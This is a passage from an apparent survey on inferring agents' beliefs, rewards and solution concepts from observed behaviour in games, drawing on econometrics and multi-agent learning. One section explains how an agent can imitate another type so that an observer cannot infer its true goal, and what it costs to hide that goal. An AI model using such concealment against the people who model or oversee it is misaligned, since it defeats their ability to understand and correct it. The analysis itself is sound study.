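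Behaviour may not reveal a player's level. In the earlier discount game, the seller charges the low price if it expects the shop to run a discount, and the shop does best to run one if it is sure that the seller expects it. Suppose a level-0 shop runs discounts out of habit. A level-1 seller expects this and charges the low price. A level-2 shop expects the low price and runs a discount, and so does a level-4 shop. An observer who sees the discounts can't tell whether the shop is at level 0, 2 or 4.

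The number of candidate models grows quickly. Three possible levels and two possible payoff functions give six models of one opponent. Two such opponents give 36 combinations, and more if a player can think that its two opponents reason at different levels.

Economists keep the number down by assuming that players come in only two or three types. The advantage of these models is that everything follows from the payoffs and the beliefs of the level-0 players. But Aguirregabiria notes that they rule out all the players predicting one another correctly, so an observer who uses one assumes from the start that some players are wrong.

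### Two firms that could enter the same market

If we assume equilibrium, we don't need to ask what the players believe, but the assumption may not determine what they will do. *Constraint Qualifications in Partial Identification* (Kaido, Molinari and Stoye, 2021) analyses a simple example in which two firms decide whether to enter a market.

Suppose the firms face this decision in many towns. A firm's gain from being the only entrant is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the two firms' gains are independent. If both enter, firm 1's gain falls by θ₁ and firm 2's by θ₂. The firms know both gains, but an observer sees only who enters.

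A firm always wants to enter if its rival stays out. If its gain is greater than its θ, it also wants to enter when its rival does. When both firms' gains are below their θs, only one can enter profitably, and it could be either. Both outcomes are equilibria, because neither firm would do better by changing only its own decision.

Suppose both firms enter in 25% of towns, only firm 1 enters in 50%, and only firm 2 enters in 25%. Two quite different pairs of payoffs fit these figures:

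| Equilibrium | Probability | θ₁ = 0.5, θ₂ = 0.5 | θ₁ = 0.25, θ₂ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both enter | (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Only firm 1 enters | (1 − θ₁)θ₂ | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Only firm 2 enters | θ₁(1 − θ₂) | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Either could be the sole entrant | θ₁θ₂ | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The model matches the data with equal θs if firm 1 always enters in towns where either firm could be the sole entrant, since 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. It also matches with unequal θs if firm 2 always enters in such towns, since 0.08 + 0.17 = 0.25. So firm 1 may enter more often because it tends to get in first, or because competition harms it less.

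This matters if someone intervenes. If a regulator made firm 1 enter every town and firm 2 knew it, firm 2 would enter half the towns under the equal θs and a third under the unequal ones.

These two pairs are the ends of a range. The data are consistent with any θ₁ from 0.25 to 0.5, with a matching θ₂ between 2/3 and 0.5. The payoffs are therefore only partially identified, but the observer can be sure that competition harms both firms.

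Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, traces the problem to the lack of a rule for selecting an equilibrium. Payoffs and noise determine which outcomes are equilibria, but not which equilibrium the firms play. In terms of structural causal models, entry isn't yet a function of its causes, so the modeller has to add a selection rule.

Some economists choose a rule, such as that the existing firm or the more profitable one moves first. The choice can strongly affect the estimates, as it does here, and the data may not show which rule is right. Others study only the number of entrants, which is the same in every equilibrium of this game. In the example, this reveals only that (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂) = 0.25, so the observer would have to assume θ₁ = θ₂ to find either value.

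A more cautious method allows any selection rule. The observed share of towns in which only firm 1 enters must be at least the probability that this outcome is the only equilibrium, and at most the probability that it is one of the equilibria. Inequalities like these give the range of θs above.

Molinari also reports that an exclusion restriction can identify the payoffs exactly. Suppose licence fees for firm 1 vary widely between towns and don't affect firm 2's profits. Where the fee is so high that firm 1 never enters, firm 2 faces no competition. Where firm 1 receives a subsidy so large that it always enters, firm 2 enters with probability 1 − θ₂. Comparing firm 2's behaviour in these towns reveals θ₂ without any assumption about how the firms select an equilibrium. But this method requires extreme fees and subsidies, which real markets may not have.

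The example also assumes that each firm knows the other's gain. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) tests how much such assumptions matter in a study of McDonald's and Burger King. Without any assumption about what the firms know, the range of payoffs that fit the data is too wide to be informative. If we assume that McDonald's knows its own profitability, and assume nothing about what Burger King knows, we can determine whether most of the effects are positive or negative.

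### Finding beliefs without assuming equilibrium

Suppose an economist wants to know what the seller expects the shop to do, and doesn't want to assume that it is right. Each week, the seller sets its price before it knows whether the shop will run a discount. Compared with the low price, the high price earns it $20 less if the shop runs a discount and $80 more if it doesn't. If b is the probability it gives to there being no discount, its expected gain from the high price is:

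−20 + 100b

The economist knows none of these numbers, but sees how often the seller charges the high price. If the seller's errors follow the softmax formula, the log-odds of a high price are proportional to the expected gain. Aguirregabiria points out that this gives one equation with three unknowns: the gain with a discount, the gain without one, and the seller's belief.

With the seller's accounts, the economist could calculate the two gains and solve for the belief. For instance, an expected gain of $30 would mean that b = 0.5. But firms' costs are rarely public.

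An exclusion restriction can replace the accounts. Suppose the shop's wage costs vary, and it runs fewer discounts when wages are high. Its wages affect the seller's profit only through the discounts. If the seller's pricing changes when the shop's wages change, the seller's expectations about the discounts must have changed.

| Shop's wages | Seller charges high price | Log-odds of high price | Weeks in which the shop actually runs no discount |
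|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 0 | 20% |
| Medium | 73% | 1 | 30% |
| High | 88% | 2 | 80% |

The log-odds rise by 1 between low and medium wages and by 2 between low and high wages. The unknown gains scale both differences by the same factor, so they cancel when the economist divides one difference by the other. The seller's belief must therefore change half as much between low and medium wages as between low and high wages.

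The shop's actual behaviour moves only a sixth as far, from 20% to 30% compared with 20% to 80%. So the seller must be wrong about the shop at one or more of the three wage levels. The economist has shown this without knowing anything about the seller's costs or revenue.

The ratio doesn't show at which wage level the seller is mistaken. If the seller is right at low and high wages, its belief at medium wages is 0.5, and it overestimates the chance of no discount. If it is right at low and medium wages, its belief at high wages is 0.4, and it greatly underestimates that chance. To find the beliefs themselves, the economist must already know them for at least two wage levels.

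The method has other requirements:

- The shop's discounts must affect the seller's profit, since otherwise the seller's expectations would have no effect on its price.
- The economist must know the distribution of the seller's errors. Aguirregabiria shows how to relax this when the cost variables are continuous and revenue is known.
- The shop's wages must not affect the seller in any other way. If the two hire from the same pool of workers, high wages for the shop probably mean high wages for the seller too.

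Wages are usually unsuitable when firms plan several years ahead. High wages this year tend to be followed by high wages next year, so they would affect the seller's long-term decisions even if the seller already knew what the shop would do this year. Aguirregabiria solves this by using a variable whose future values depend on what the rival does now and not on the variable's present value, such as the number of stores a rival chain had last year. Once we know how many stores it will have this year, last year's number doesn't help us predict the future any better.

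### Burger King's mistaken beliefs

Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games When Players' Beliefs Are Not in Equilibrium*, used this approach to study where McDonald's and Burger King opened restaurants in the United Kingdom.

The exclusion restriction is that a chain's profit doesn't depend directly on the restaurants its rival had last year. Those restaurants affect the rival's own profit, because it has already paid to open them, so they help to predict what the rival will do.

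Aguirregabiria and Magesan obtained the two known beliefs by assuming that each chain correctly predicted its rival's behaviour in markets close to the rival's existing restaurants. They allowed the chains to be wrong about markets further away. In an earlier version of the paper, they note that researchers could instead ask firms what they expect in some situations.

They found significant evidence of biased beliefs. Burger King held these beliefs, according to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, a survey of research on competition over time (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021).

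Aguirregabiria and Magesan also found that assuming correct beliefs made competition between the chains look less important than it was. The seller example shows how this can happen. Suppose the seller's beliefs are really 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Moving from certainty of a discount to certainty of no discount would then raise the log-odds of a high price by about 3.3. An economist who assumed that the seller's beliefs matched the shop's behaviour, and fitted a straight line to the three points, would estimate only 2.9, because the seller's prices respond to its own expectations and follow the shop's actual behaviour less closely.

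The result about Burger King depends on the assumption that the chains' beliefs about nearby markets were correct. If they weren't, the estimated beliefs about distant markets would also be wrong. The seller's estimated beliefs similarly depend on which two wage levels the economist trusts. The assumption about nearby markets is plausible because firms have more chance to learn about places where their rivals already operate.

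Other studies in the survey also find biased beliefs, mostly in new or recently deregulated markets, such as electricity in Texas and liquor in Washington State. An observer should probably be most reluctant to assume equilibrium when players have had little experience with one another.

### Telling one kind of play from another

A solution concept is a rule for predicting how players will behave, given their payoffs. Nash equilibrium and level-k reasoning are two examples. Kashaev and Salcedo (2019) show in *Discerning Solution Concepts* that two solution concepts can fit the same data but lead to opposite policy recommendations.

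In Kashaev and Salcedo's example, two firms again decide whether to enter a market. A firm earns η if it enters alone and nothing if both enter, and it pays an entry cost either way. The cost can be negative, in which case the firm always enters. Under Nash equilibrium, exactly one firm enters when either could profit alone and neither could profit if both entered. Kashaev and Salcedo compare this with cautious play, in which each firm fears that the other will enter, so both stay out.

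Suppose costs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Cautious play with η = 0.84 then gives the same results as Nash play with η = 0.36, provided that the more profitable firm is the one that enters in the Nash case. A government then offers firm 1 a subsidy of 0.44 for entering markets that firm 2 stays out of:

| | Cautious play, η = 0.84 | Nash play, η = 0.36 |
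|---|---|---|
| Markets with two firms | 25% | 25% |
| Markets with one firm | 62% | 62% |
| Markets with no firm | 13% | 13% |
| Markets with no firm after the subsidy | 14% | 8% |

If the firms are cautious, the subsidy slightly reduces the number of places with service, whereas a government that assumed Nash play would expect an increase. Before the subsidy, firm 2 was willing to enter markets that firm 1 would certainly avoid. The subsidy makes some of those markets attractive to firm 1, so firm 2 now fears competition there and stays out. Firm 1 fears competition too and also stays out.

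Kashaev and Salcedo prove that researchers can tell such solution concepts apart if they observe, for each firm, a variable that affects only that firm's payoff and varies without limit. In the airline industry, this might be the distance from a city to the airline's existing network. Researchers can use how entry changes with these variables to work out how firms behave at each combination of payoffs, including those where Nash play predicts one entrant and cautious play predicts none.

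They also assume that the firms know each other's payoffs and that the hidden part of those payoffs follows a normal distribution, or one with similar properties. Real distances have limits, so it might still be impossible to distinguish some solution concepts with an actual dataset.

### Models that can fit any behaviour

Players also make mistakes. In a quantal response equilibrium, they choose better actions more often than worse ones, and their beliefs about one another take these mistakes into account. The usual version uses the softmax formula, which predicts, for example, that a player that expects to earn $200 more from a high price than from a low one will choose the high price more than half of the time.

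If the modeller can choose any distribution of errors, the model no longer makes this prediction. Suppose the player chooses the high price only 30% of the time. The modeller could say that a hidden influence lowers the value of the high price by $300 with probability 0.7 and raises it by $700 with probability 0.3. The influence averages zero, but it makes the low price more attractive than the high price 70% of the time. A similar adjustment can match any other frequency, so a good fit would be no evidence that the model is right.

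Liu, Vuong and Xu (2018) prove a related result in *Rationalization and Identification of Binary Games with Correlated Types*, where each player has private information about its own payoff. If the players' private information can be correlated in any way, equilibrium can explain almost any pattern of choices between two actions.

Further assumptions make the model testable. Economists often assume that players' private information is independent and that players always play the same equilibrium in the same circumstances. The players' choices should then be independent in markets that look alike to the observer. The entry data above would fail this test. Firm 1 entered 75% of towns and firm 2 entered 50%, so the two firms should have entered the same town 37.5% of the time, but they did so only 25% of the time.

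The failure wouldn't show which assumption was wrong. The firms might know each other's payoffs, as they do in the entry example, or some hidden feature of each town might affect both firms. Quantal response models can likewise be tested if the distribution of errors is kept fixed while the payoffs change, because the model then predicts how behaviour will change.

### Inferring several agents' rewards at once

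Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning extends the earlier single-agent problem by inferring the rewards of several agents whose actions affect one another. Economists study much the same problem when they estimate payoffs in games that last many periods.

Every ambiguity about a single agent's rewards carries over to games, because a single-agent problem is a game in which the other players have no influence. Aguirregabiria and colleagues describe a further difficulty that Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues identified in 2017. An observer can often predict the effect of adding a known amount to a single agent's rewards, even if the original rewards are uncertain, but this may be impossible with several agents.

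For example, a commuter's past bus trips to the station don't show whether the commuter finds boarding the bus rewarding or only wants to get home. Suppose the driver goes to the station because the company pays a bonus for it, and the company then cancels the bonus. An observer might correctly predict that the driver will no longer go there. But the bus would then take the commuter somewhere else, and the commuter's response depends on the rewards that past trips left uncertain.

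Changes in other agents' behaviour can also help the observer infer an agent's rewards. If the driver had taken a different route in the past, the commuter's choices on those days would have provided evidence from a second environment. To use that evidence, the observer would have to know what the commuter expected the driver to do, so uncertainty about the commuter's beliefs would leave the observer uncertain about the commuter's rewards.

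### Threats that nobody tests

All of these methods learn from situations that actually occur. Suppose every proposer in the ultimatum game offers at least 0.4 of the pot. In Clifton's model, the responder accepts all such offers whatever the values of F and I. A responder that would accept a tiny share and one that would refuse 0.39 would have the same record, so the observer can't even learn the sum of F and I.

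In game theory, a situation is off the path of play if it never arises when everyone follows their strategies. What a player would do in such a situation can still determine what everyone does. Suppose an established firm threatens a price war against any newcomer. A newcomer would earn $10 million if the firm tolerated it and lose $20 million in a price war, so it stays out if it thinks the probability of a price war is above one third.

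If nobody ever enters, an observer who knows these figures can infer that potential newcomers take the threat seriously, but not whether the established firm would carry it out. Assuming a Nash equilibrium doesn't help, because the firm loses nothing by making the threat while everyone stays out. Subgame perfect equilibrium, a stricter solution concept, requires that players would want to carry out any threat they make. Under that assumption, the observer can work out whether the firm would carry out its threat only if they already know how much a price war would cost it.

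A newcomer that wrongly expects a price war may never discover its mistake either, because if it stays out of the market, it never sees evidence against its belief. Aguirregabiria and colleagues describe a solution concept that allows for this, called experience-based equilibrium, in which players' estimates of their future profits have to be accurate only in situations that keep recurring.

Clifton is concerned with more dangerous cases, such as a country that mistakes a sincere nuclear threat for a bluff. If nobody has done what the threat was meant to prevent, a long peace is consistent with either a sincere threat or a bluff.

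One player's mistakes sometimes provide evidence about the other player. If a proposer makes an unusually low offer by mistake in 1% of rounds, 500 rounds would contain about five such offers, and the responder's reactions would begin to show how low an offer it will accept. But a responder that recognises a mistake may be more forgiving than it would be if the proposer were deliberately trying to exploit it.

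## What if the agent hides its reasoning or adapts to being modelled?

So far, the agent has mostly behaved as it would if nobody were studying it. But a seller that knows the shop is watching its prices may set some prices to mislead the shop, and may change its pricing rule once the shop starts to anticipate its prices.

An agent can hide its beliefs or goals from an observer who sees only its behaviour, and it has reason to do so whenever it gains more than it loses by hiding them. In some games where two agents are learning about each other, at least one of them never learns to predict the other, however long they play.

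### Acting like a different type

In game theory, a player's type is the private information that affects its choices, such as its costs. Different types pool if they act the same way. Clifton notes that agents sometimes do this to make their private information unidentifiable.

Suppose an established firm has branches in several towns, and newcomers consider entering the towns one after another. A strong firm has such low costs that it profits from a price war. A weak firm loses $2 million by fighting a newcomer today but gains $3 million if the fight deters later ones. Newcomers believe the firm is weak with probability 0.3.

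If a newcomer enters the first town, a weak firm is $1 million better off fighting, so it fights, as a strong firm would. After the price war, the probability that the firm is weak is still 0.3 × 1 ÷ (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3, so the later newcomers have learned nothing about the firm's type.

The price war still deters them. In the last town, a weak firm would have nobody left to deter and would give in, so a newcomer there expects a price war with probability 0.7. This newcomer has the same payoffs as the one in the earlier price-war example, and it stays out because the probability is above one third. If the firm had given in at the start, everyone would have known it was weak.

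The process model has an arrow from the firm's type to its decision, but in the first town the structural function gives the same output for both types. The types would act differently in the last town, but nobody enters there, so the difference is never observed.

### Signals that are too costly to copy

Types separate when they act differently, so that an agent's action reveals its type. If a price war cost the weak firm $4 million, fighting would leave it $1 million worse off, so it would give in. A fight would then prove that the firm was strong. If the price war cost exactly $3 million, the weak firm would be indifferent between fighting and giving in, and might fight half the time. A fight would then lower the probability that the firm was weak from 0.3 to 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.18.

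A costly signal separates a stronger type from a weaker one if the benefit of being taken for the stronger type is more than the signal costs the stronger type but less than it costs the weaker one. In the earlier hiring example, a job was worth 5 and university cost a hard worker 1 and a lazy one 2, so everyone went and a degree didn't show which type a worker was.

If university cost each of them 3.5 more, the hard worker would pay 4.5 and still go, and the lazy worker would face a cost of 5.5 and stay away. The firm could then tell them apart, but the hard worker's net gain would fall from 4 to 0.5. If university cost each of them 5 more, nobody would go.

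### What it costs to hide a goal

An agent can use the same kind of imitation to hide what it wants. Recall that once the profit-seeking and revenue-seeking sellers have seen an accurate market survey, they charge different prices when demand is high. In such a week, they expect:

| Price | Profit-seeking seller's profit | Revenue-seeking seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $8 | $357.50 | $440 |
| $5 | $350 | $500 |

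Left alone, the profit-seeking seller would charge $8 and the revenue-seeking one $5. Now suppose either seller would gain $20 a week if the shop mistook it for the other. The profit-seeking seller can cause this mistake by charging $5, which costs it only $7.50. The revenue-seeking seller would have to charge $8, which would cost it $60, more than it would gain. Both sellers therefore charge $5.

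If the shop used Bayesian inverse planning and assumed that prices serve only the seller's ordinary goal, it would conclude that both sellers seek revenue. It could allow for deception by including the benefit of misleading the shop in the seller's utility, but it would then have to infer that benefit too.

The shop can learn more from choices that would be expensive to fake. Barring pricing errors, a price of $8 would be good evidence that the seller wanted profit, because the revenue-seeking seller would lose so much by charging it. The shop could also look at weeks with ten times as many customers, when hiding its goal would cost the profit-seeking seller $75. That seller would charge $8 unless it also gained more from misleading the shop in those weeks.

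### Learning to predict an opponent

Agents that are learning about each other can be hard to predict even if none of them is trying to mislead the others. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, give conditions under which such learning succeeds. The players are in an infinitely repeated game, and each knows its own payoffs and maximises their expected value. Each starts with beliefs about the others' strategies and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule.

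If each player's beliefs give positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use (a "grain of truth"), the players learn to predict one another's future play, and their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose the shop is 99% sure that its rival sets prices by tossing a coin, and gives a 1% probability to the rival copying the shop's last price. After ten weeks of matching prices, the probability of copying rises to 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 ÷ 1,024), or about 91%. If the shop had started by giving copying a probability of zero, no number of matching prices would have raised it.

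As with threats that nobody tests, the shop could still be wrong about how the rival would respond to a price the shop never tries.

### Nachbar's objection

The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because each player has to predict a strategy that depends on the other player's beliefs. Suppose the shop and the seller each think that the other charges the high price with some fixed probability every week. Each estimates that probability from a tally of the other's past prices, and chooses the price that is best against its current estimate. Each therefore charges the high price for certain in some weeks and the low price for certain in others. Neither uses a fixed probability, so each gave zero probability to the strategy the other is actually using.

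Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, shows that this happens in many repeated games. If the players' beliefs are diverse enough, each chooses a strategy that its opponent was certain it would not play. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalises the result. It proves that for a large class of games, no beliefs satisfy all of these conditions:

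- **Learnability.** Each player would learn to predict any strategy that it considers possible.
- **Consistency.** Each player has a best response among the strategies that its opponent considers possible.
- **Diversity.** The strategies the players consider possible are varied enough that the players haven't, in effect, coordinated in advance.

In the proof, each strategy has an "evil twin", an opponent's strategy that would make a player regret its own strategy once it had learned to predict the opponent. A strategy can't be the shop's best choice if the shop thinks its rival might be playing that strategy's evil twin and the shop would learn to predict the twin. Diversity ensures that every strategy the rival expects from the shop has an evil twin among those the shop expects from the rival.

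Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players only need to be able to predict the strategies a rational opponent would use. Suppose two shops both gain if they discount different products. If one shop always discounts bread, its evil twin does the same, which hurts the twin as much as its rival. A rational shop wouldn't do this, so its rival never needs to learn to predict it. Norman shows that Bayesian learning can therefore succeed in many coordination games. The difficulty remains in games where the evil twin benefits from being unpredictable.

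### Rational players who can't predict each other

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) proves that in some of those games no beliefs or learning methods would be good enough. Its main example is matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ.

Suppose the shop and the seller decide each week whether to hold a sale. The seller gains if they make the same choice, and the shop gains if they make different ones. If the shop is sure that the seller will hold a sale, it won't hold one itself. But a seller that predicts this won't hold one either, so the shop's prediction is wrong. Both can predict correctly only if at least one of them chooses at random and the other knows the probabilities.

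A rational player chooses at random only if it is exactly indifferent. Suppose a matching sale is worth $103 to the seller, a matching week without sales is worth $98, and a mismatch is worth nothing. The seller is indifferent only if it thinks the probability of the shop holding a sale is exactly 98/201. Its forecast depends on what has happened so far, and after ten weeks there are only finitely many possible histories. If the seller's payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, the chance that any of those forecasts equals the probability needed for indifference is zero.

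This argument covers players who care only about the current week. Foster and Young extend it to players who plan ahead, under these conditions:

- The game has two players and is zero-sum before small random amounts are added to the payoffs.
- In every Nash equilibrium of that original game, both players choose at random among all their actions.
- The random amounts are set once, at the start, and each player knows only its own payoffs.
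- Each player maximises its expected payoff, giving less weight to later weeks, and bases its forecasts only on past actions.

If the random amounts are small enough, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium. Predicting means getting the probabilities of the other player's actions approximately right most of the time, not guessing every action correctly.

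These results are compatible because they start from different assumptions:

| Source | Main assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Lehrer | Beliefs give some probability to the strategies actually played | Players learn to predict each other |
| Nachbar | Beliefs are diverse and learnable | In many games, best responses are strategies the opponent had ruled out |
| Norman | Only rational play has to be learnable | Learning can succeed in many coordination games |
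| Foster and Young | Payoffs are private and equilibrium requires random choices | At least one player never learns to predict |

So the players in Foster and Young's games can't all have beliefs with a grain of truth, because they would then learn to predict each other.

An outside observer may predict better than the players. Foster and Young point out that in matching pennies, if both players respond to each other's past frequencies, their long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium. An economist could correctly predict that the shop will hold a sale in about half of all weeks, even if the seller can't predict what it will do next week.

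*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a very broad set of strategies that contains a grain of truth. The set includes every strategy a computer program could carry out, as well as best responses to beliefs about the whole set. The players consult a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that gives them all consistent answers about what they and the others will do. A computer can approximate the oracle as closely as we like, but it can't determine how close its approximation is.

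For players who don't know the game, Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which each player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its probability, and acts as if it were true. Their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply to these players, because they may choose at random even when one action has a higher expected payoff.

### Data from an agent that adapts

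If the seller is learning about the shop, its pricing rule isn't a fixed structural function. Suppose that in the first year the seller charges the high price after 74% of strong signals and 26% of weak ones. The shop works this out and starts undercutting the seller. In the second year, the seller does the opposite of what the shop expects, so the figures become 26% and 74%. If the shop pools the data from both years, it finds a high price after 50% of strong signals and 50% of weak ones, and concludes that the seller ignores the signal, even though the seller used it in both years.

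Combining the two years' data can also create a relationship that didn't exist in either year. Suppose that in the first year the shop runs a discount in 20% of weeks, the seller charges the low price in 20% of weeks, and the two choices are independent. In the second year, both figures rise to 80%, and the choices are still independent. In the combined data, the seller charges the low price in 68% of weeks with a discount and 32% of weeks without one. The shop might wrongly add an arrow from its discount to the seller's price, as if the seller could see the discount in advance.

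The shop can restore a fixed function by adding a variable M for what the seller has learned about the shop. The price then depends on B, M and noise, and M depends on both sides' past actions. But 100 weeks of data are now one example of a learning process rather than 100 examples of the same pricing rule, so the shop has to assume something about how the seller learns, or observe many sellers that learn in the same way.

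Computer programs that learn by trial and error face the same problem. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, note that standard reinforcement learning assumes the environment's rules stay the same, which is false when the environment contains other learners. Some algorithms try to predict how their actions will affect what other agents learn, but they often assume the other agents aren't doing the same.

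### When each choice depends on the other

When two agents learn about each other, their graph has no cycles if each week has its own variables. The shop's price this week affects the seller's price next week, which affects the shop's price the week after. If the data include only the final, settled prices, the graph has a cycle because each of those prices depends on the other.

In *Equilibrium Causal Games*, Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026) model such systems as SCMs whose graphs can contain cycles. To find the effect of an intervention, they change a player's action, a player's payoffs, the set of players or the rule for choosing among several equilibria, and then solve for the new equilibrium.

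One of their examples works like this for the shop and the seller. Each orders stock according to the demand for its own products, and orders half a unit less for every extra unit the other orders:

- seller's order = seller's demand − 0.5 × shop's order + noise
- shop's order = shop's demand − 0.5 × seller's order + noise

Suppose the seller's demand rises by 1 unit. The seller orders 1 more, the shop responds by ordering 0.5 less, the seller then orders another 0.25 more, and so on. The seller's order ends up 1.33 higher and the shop's 0.67 lower. If a regulator instead forced the seller to order 1 unit more than before, the seller would no longer respond to the shop, and the shop's order would fall by 0.5.

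A modeller who left out the cycle would draw an arrow from each side's demand to its own order and none between the orders. This graph implies that the orders are unrelated once we know both levels of demand, but in equilibrium their correlation is −0.80.

Dadgostari and Nazemi give two ways to identify the effects of interventions from passive data. One is to adjust for measured common causes, which works even if the outcome is part of a cycle. In their example, a treatment raises an outcome by 1 directly and by a total of 1.43 once feedback is included. A simple comparison gives 2.14 because the treatment and the outcome share a common cause, but adjusting for it gives the correct 1.43. The adjustment requires, among other things, that the treatment doesn't affect the variable being adjusted for and that the model has a unique equilibrium.

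The other way applies to linear models and uses a graphical test, the half-trek criterion, to check whether the covariances of the visible variables determine the coefficients. For them to do so, we typically need something like an exclusion restriction. Suppose the seller's demand is visible, is unrelated to the shop's demand and affects the shop only through the seller's order. We can then divide the shop's change of −0.67 by the seller's change of 1.33 to get −0.5, which is how strongly the shop responds to the seller.

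### When the orders alone can't settle the effects

Now suppose that an observer sees only the two orders, and that all the variation in them comes from independent, normally distributed noise. The orders provide three useful numbers: two variances and a covariance. The model has four unknowns, which are the two responses and the two noise variances. All these pairs of responses fit the data equally well:

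| Shop's response to 1 more unit from the seller | Seller's response to 1 more unit from the shop |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.8 |
| +0.5 | −0.93 |

The observer can't even tell whether forcing the seller to order more would make the shop order more or less.

Dadgostari and Nazemi explain this ambiguity as a rotation. Each order is a weighted sum of two independent hidden sources of noise. If we scale the sources to have equal variance, plot them on two axes and rotate the axes, we get two new sources. When the original sources are normally distributed, the new ones are also normal and independent, and with suitable weights they produce exactly the same orders. Variances and covariances therefore identify the hidden sources only up to a rotation. The same problem arises in any group of variables that can all influence one another and that nothing outside the group affects.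 In one example with three variables, the effect of one variable on another is 0.218 in one model and −1.352 in another, although both models have the same covariances.

If the noise isn't normally distributed, rotating the sources generally makes them dependent, so the data can rule the rotation out. It also helps if the observer knows that the shop and the seller respond equally strongly to each other, because then only −0.5 and −2 fit. With −2, each round of adjustments would be larger than the last, so an observer who assumes that the orders settle by gradual adjustment can choose −0.5. Dadgostari and Nazemi warn that this assumption would give the wrong answer in some of their models of competing firms.

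Hidden beliefs make the problem worse. Suppose a seller's beliefs about demand and competition influence each other, and the observer sees only actions that mix the two in unknown proportions. If the model is linear, the observer can learn nothing from passive data about how strongly each belief affects the other without knowing more about the beliefs or how they affect the actions. This is true even if the noise isn't normal.

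### Hidden causes of both actions and payoffs

A player's instincts can reflect circumstances that also affect its payoff. *Sequential Causal Games* (Maiti and Bareinboim, 2026) uses SCMs to represent this in games with several steps. In its version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two suspects decide whether to stay silent or betray each other. Hidden circumstances, such as the strength of the evidence, affect both their instincts and their prison sentences.

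In one environment, the suspects' instincts read the circumstances correctly, telling them to stay silent when things are favourable and betray when they aren't. In the other, their instincts always get it backwards. The average payoffs per round are:

| What both suspects do | Instincts are right | Instincts are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Copy each other's last move, starting with silence | −1 | −1 |
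| Always betray | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Follow instinct | 0 | −2.4 |
| Do the opposite of their instincts | −2.4 | 0 |

An experimenter who dictated the suspects' moves couldn't tell the two environments apart, because setting a move from outside removes the influence of the hidden circumstances on it. Watching the suspects follow their instincts would distinguish the environments, so here passive observation provides information that experiments on the actions don't.

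A suspect does best here by noticing its instinct before deciding whether to follow it. Maiti and Bareinboim call this a counterfactual strategy because the player considers what a different action would achieve in the circumstances that produced its instinct. They prove that a player's best counterfactual strategy is always at least as good as its best strategy that ignores instinct.

They also tested the idea in a simplified form of poker with three cards. In their model, a player's card affects its body language, which affects the opponent's intuition. Players who used these intuitions won money from players who followed the standard equilibrium strategy. The result depends on the assumption that body language reveals something about the card, but it shows that a player can disguise its bets perfectly and still reveal its card in some other way.

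In a follow-up, *Learning in Causal Markov Games*, Maiti and Bareinboim ask whether a player can learn how its opponent's unseen instincts affect the game. Both players first choose their actions at random for a long time. The payoffs after each pair of actions then follow a mixture of distributions, one for each instinct the opponent might have had. If those distributions differ enough, a statistical procedure can separate them.

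After 100,000 random rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a player using this method averaged close to 0 per round. Opponents that copied its last move averaged about −3.5, and those that always betrayed averaged about −2.3. But the method requires the opponent to play at random during the learning phase, and an opponent that wanted to hide its instincts could refuse to do so.

Two agents' actions can also share a hidden cause because the agents run the same program. Meulemans and colleagues discuss a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an AI agent. In the causal graph, arrows run from the program to each copy's choice, but not between the choices. An agent that compares interventions on its own choice treats the other copy's choice as fixed and betrays the other copy. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do stays silent. Both agents could agree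 on every arrow in the graph, so to predict the choice, an observer would also have to know which way the agent reasons.

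## How far can an agent's choices in new situations be predicted?

A shop that can't work out its rival's world model may still be able to rule out some prices the rival might charge after a change in the market. Bellot and colleagues study predictions of this kind by considering every SCM that fits an agent's past behaviour and looking for choices that would not be optimal in the new situation under any of those models.

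An observer can sometimes prove that an agent will avoid an action in circumstances where nobody has seen it act. To do so, the observer must know what the agent wants, and usually the new circumstances must already have been common in the old data.

### What the observer has to assume

The main results rest on three assumptions:

- **Expected utility.** The agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility in its world model.
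- **Observed utility.** The observer's data include a variable Y, between 0 and 1, that measures how good each outcome was for the agent.
- **Grounding.** The agent is right about what its decisions lead to in the observed environment. In symbols, P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d, where V stands for all the visible variables, P̂_d for the agent's probabilities and P_d for the true ones.

A grounded agent knows what happens when it acts, but it may be wrong about why. Two grounded agents can therefore predict different results from an intervention that neither has seen, as the causal hierarchy theorem would lead us to expect.

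The preference gap between two decisions, d and d*, is the expected utility of d minus the expected utility of d*, both calculated in the agent's world model after the intervention. The observer can't calculate this gap but can find its lowest value across all grounded models. If that value is above zero, the agent will not choose d*.

An agent is weakly predictable in a situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. If a rival has five possible prices and the shop can rule out two of them, the rival is weakly predictable. When there are only two options, weak and strong predictability are the same.

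### Two models of the same patients

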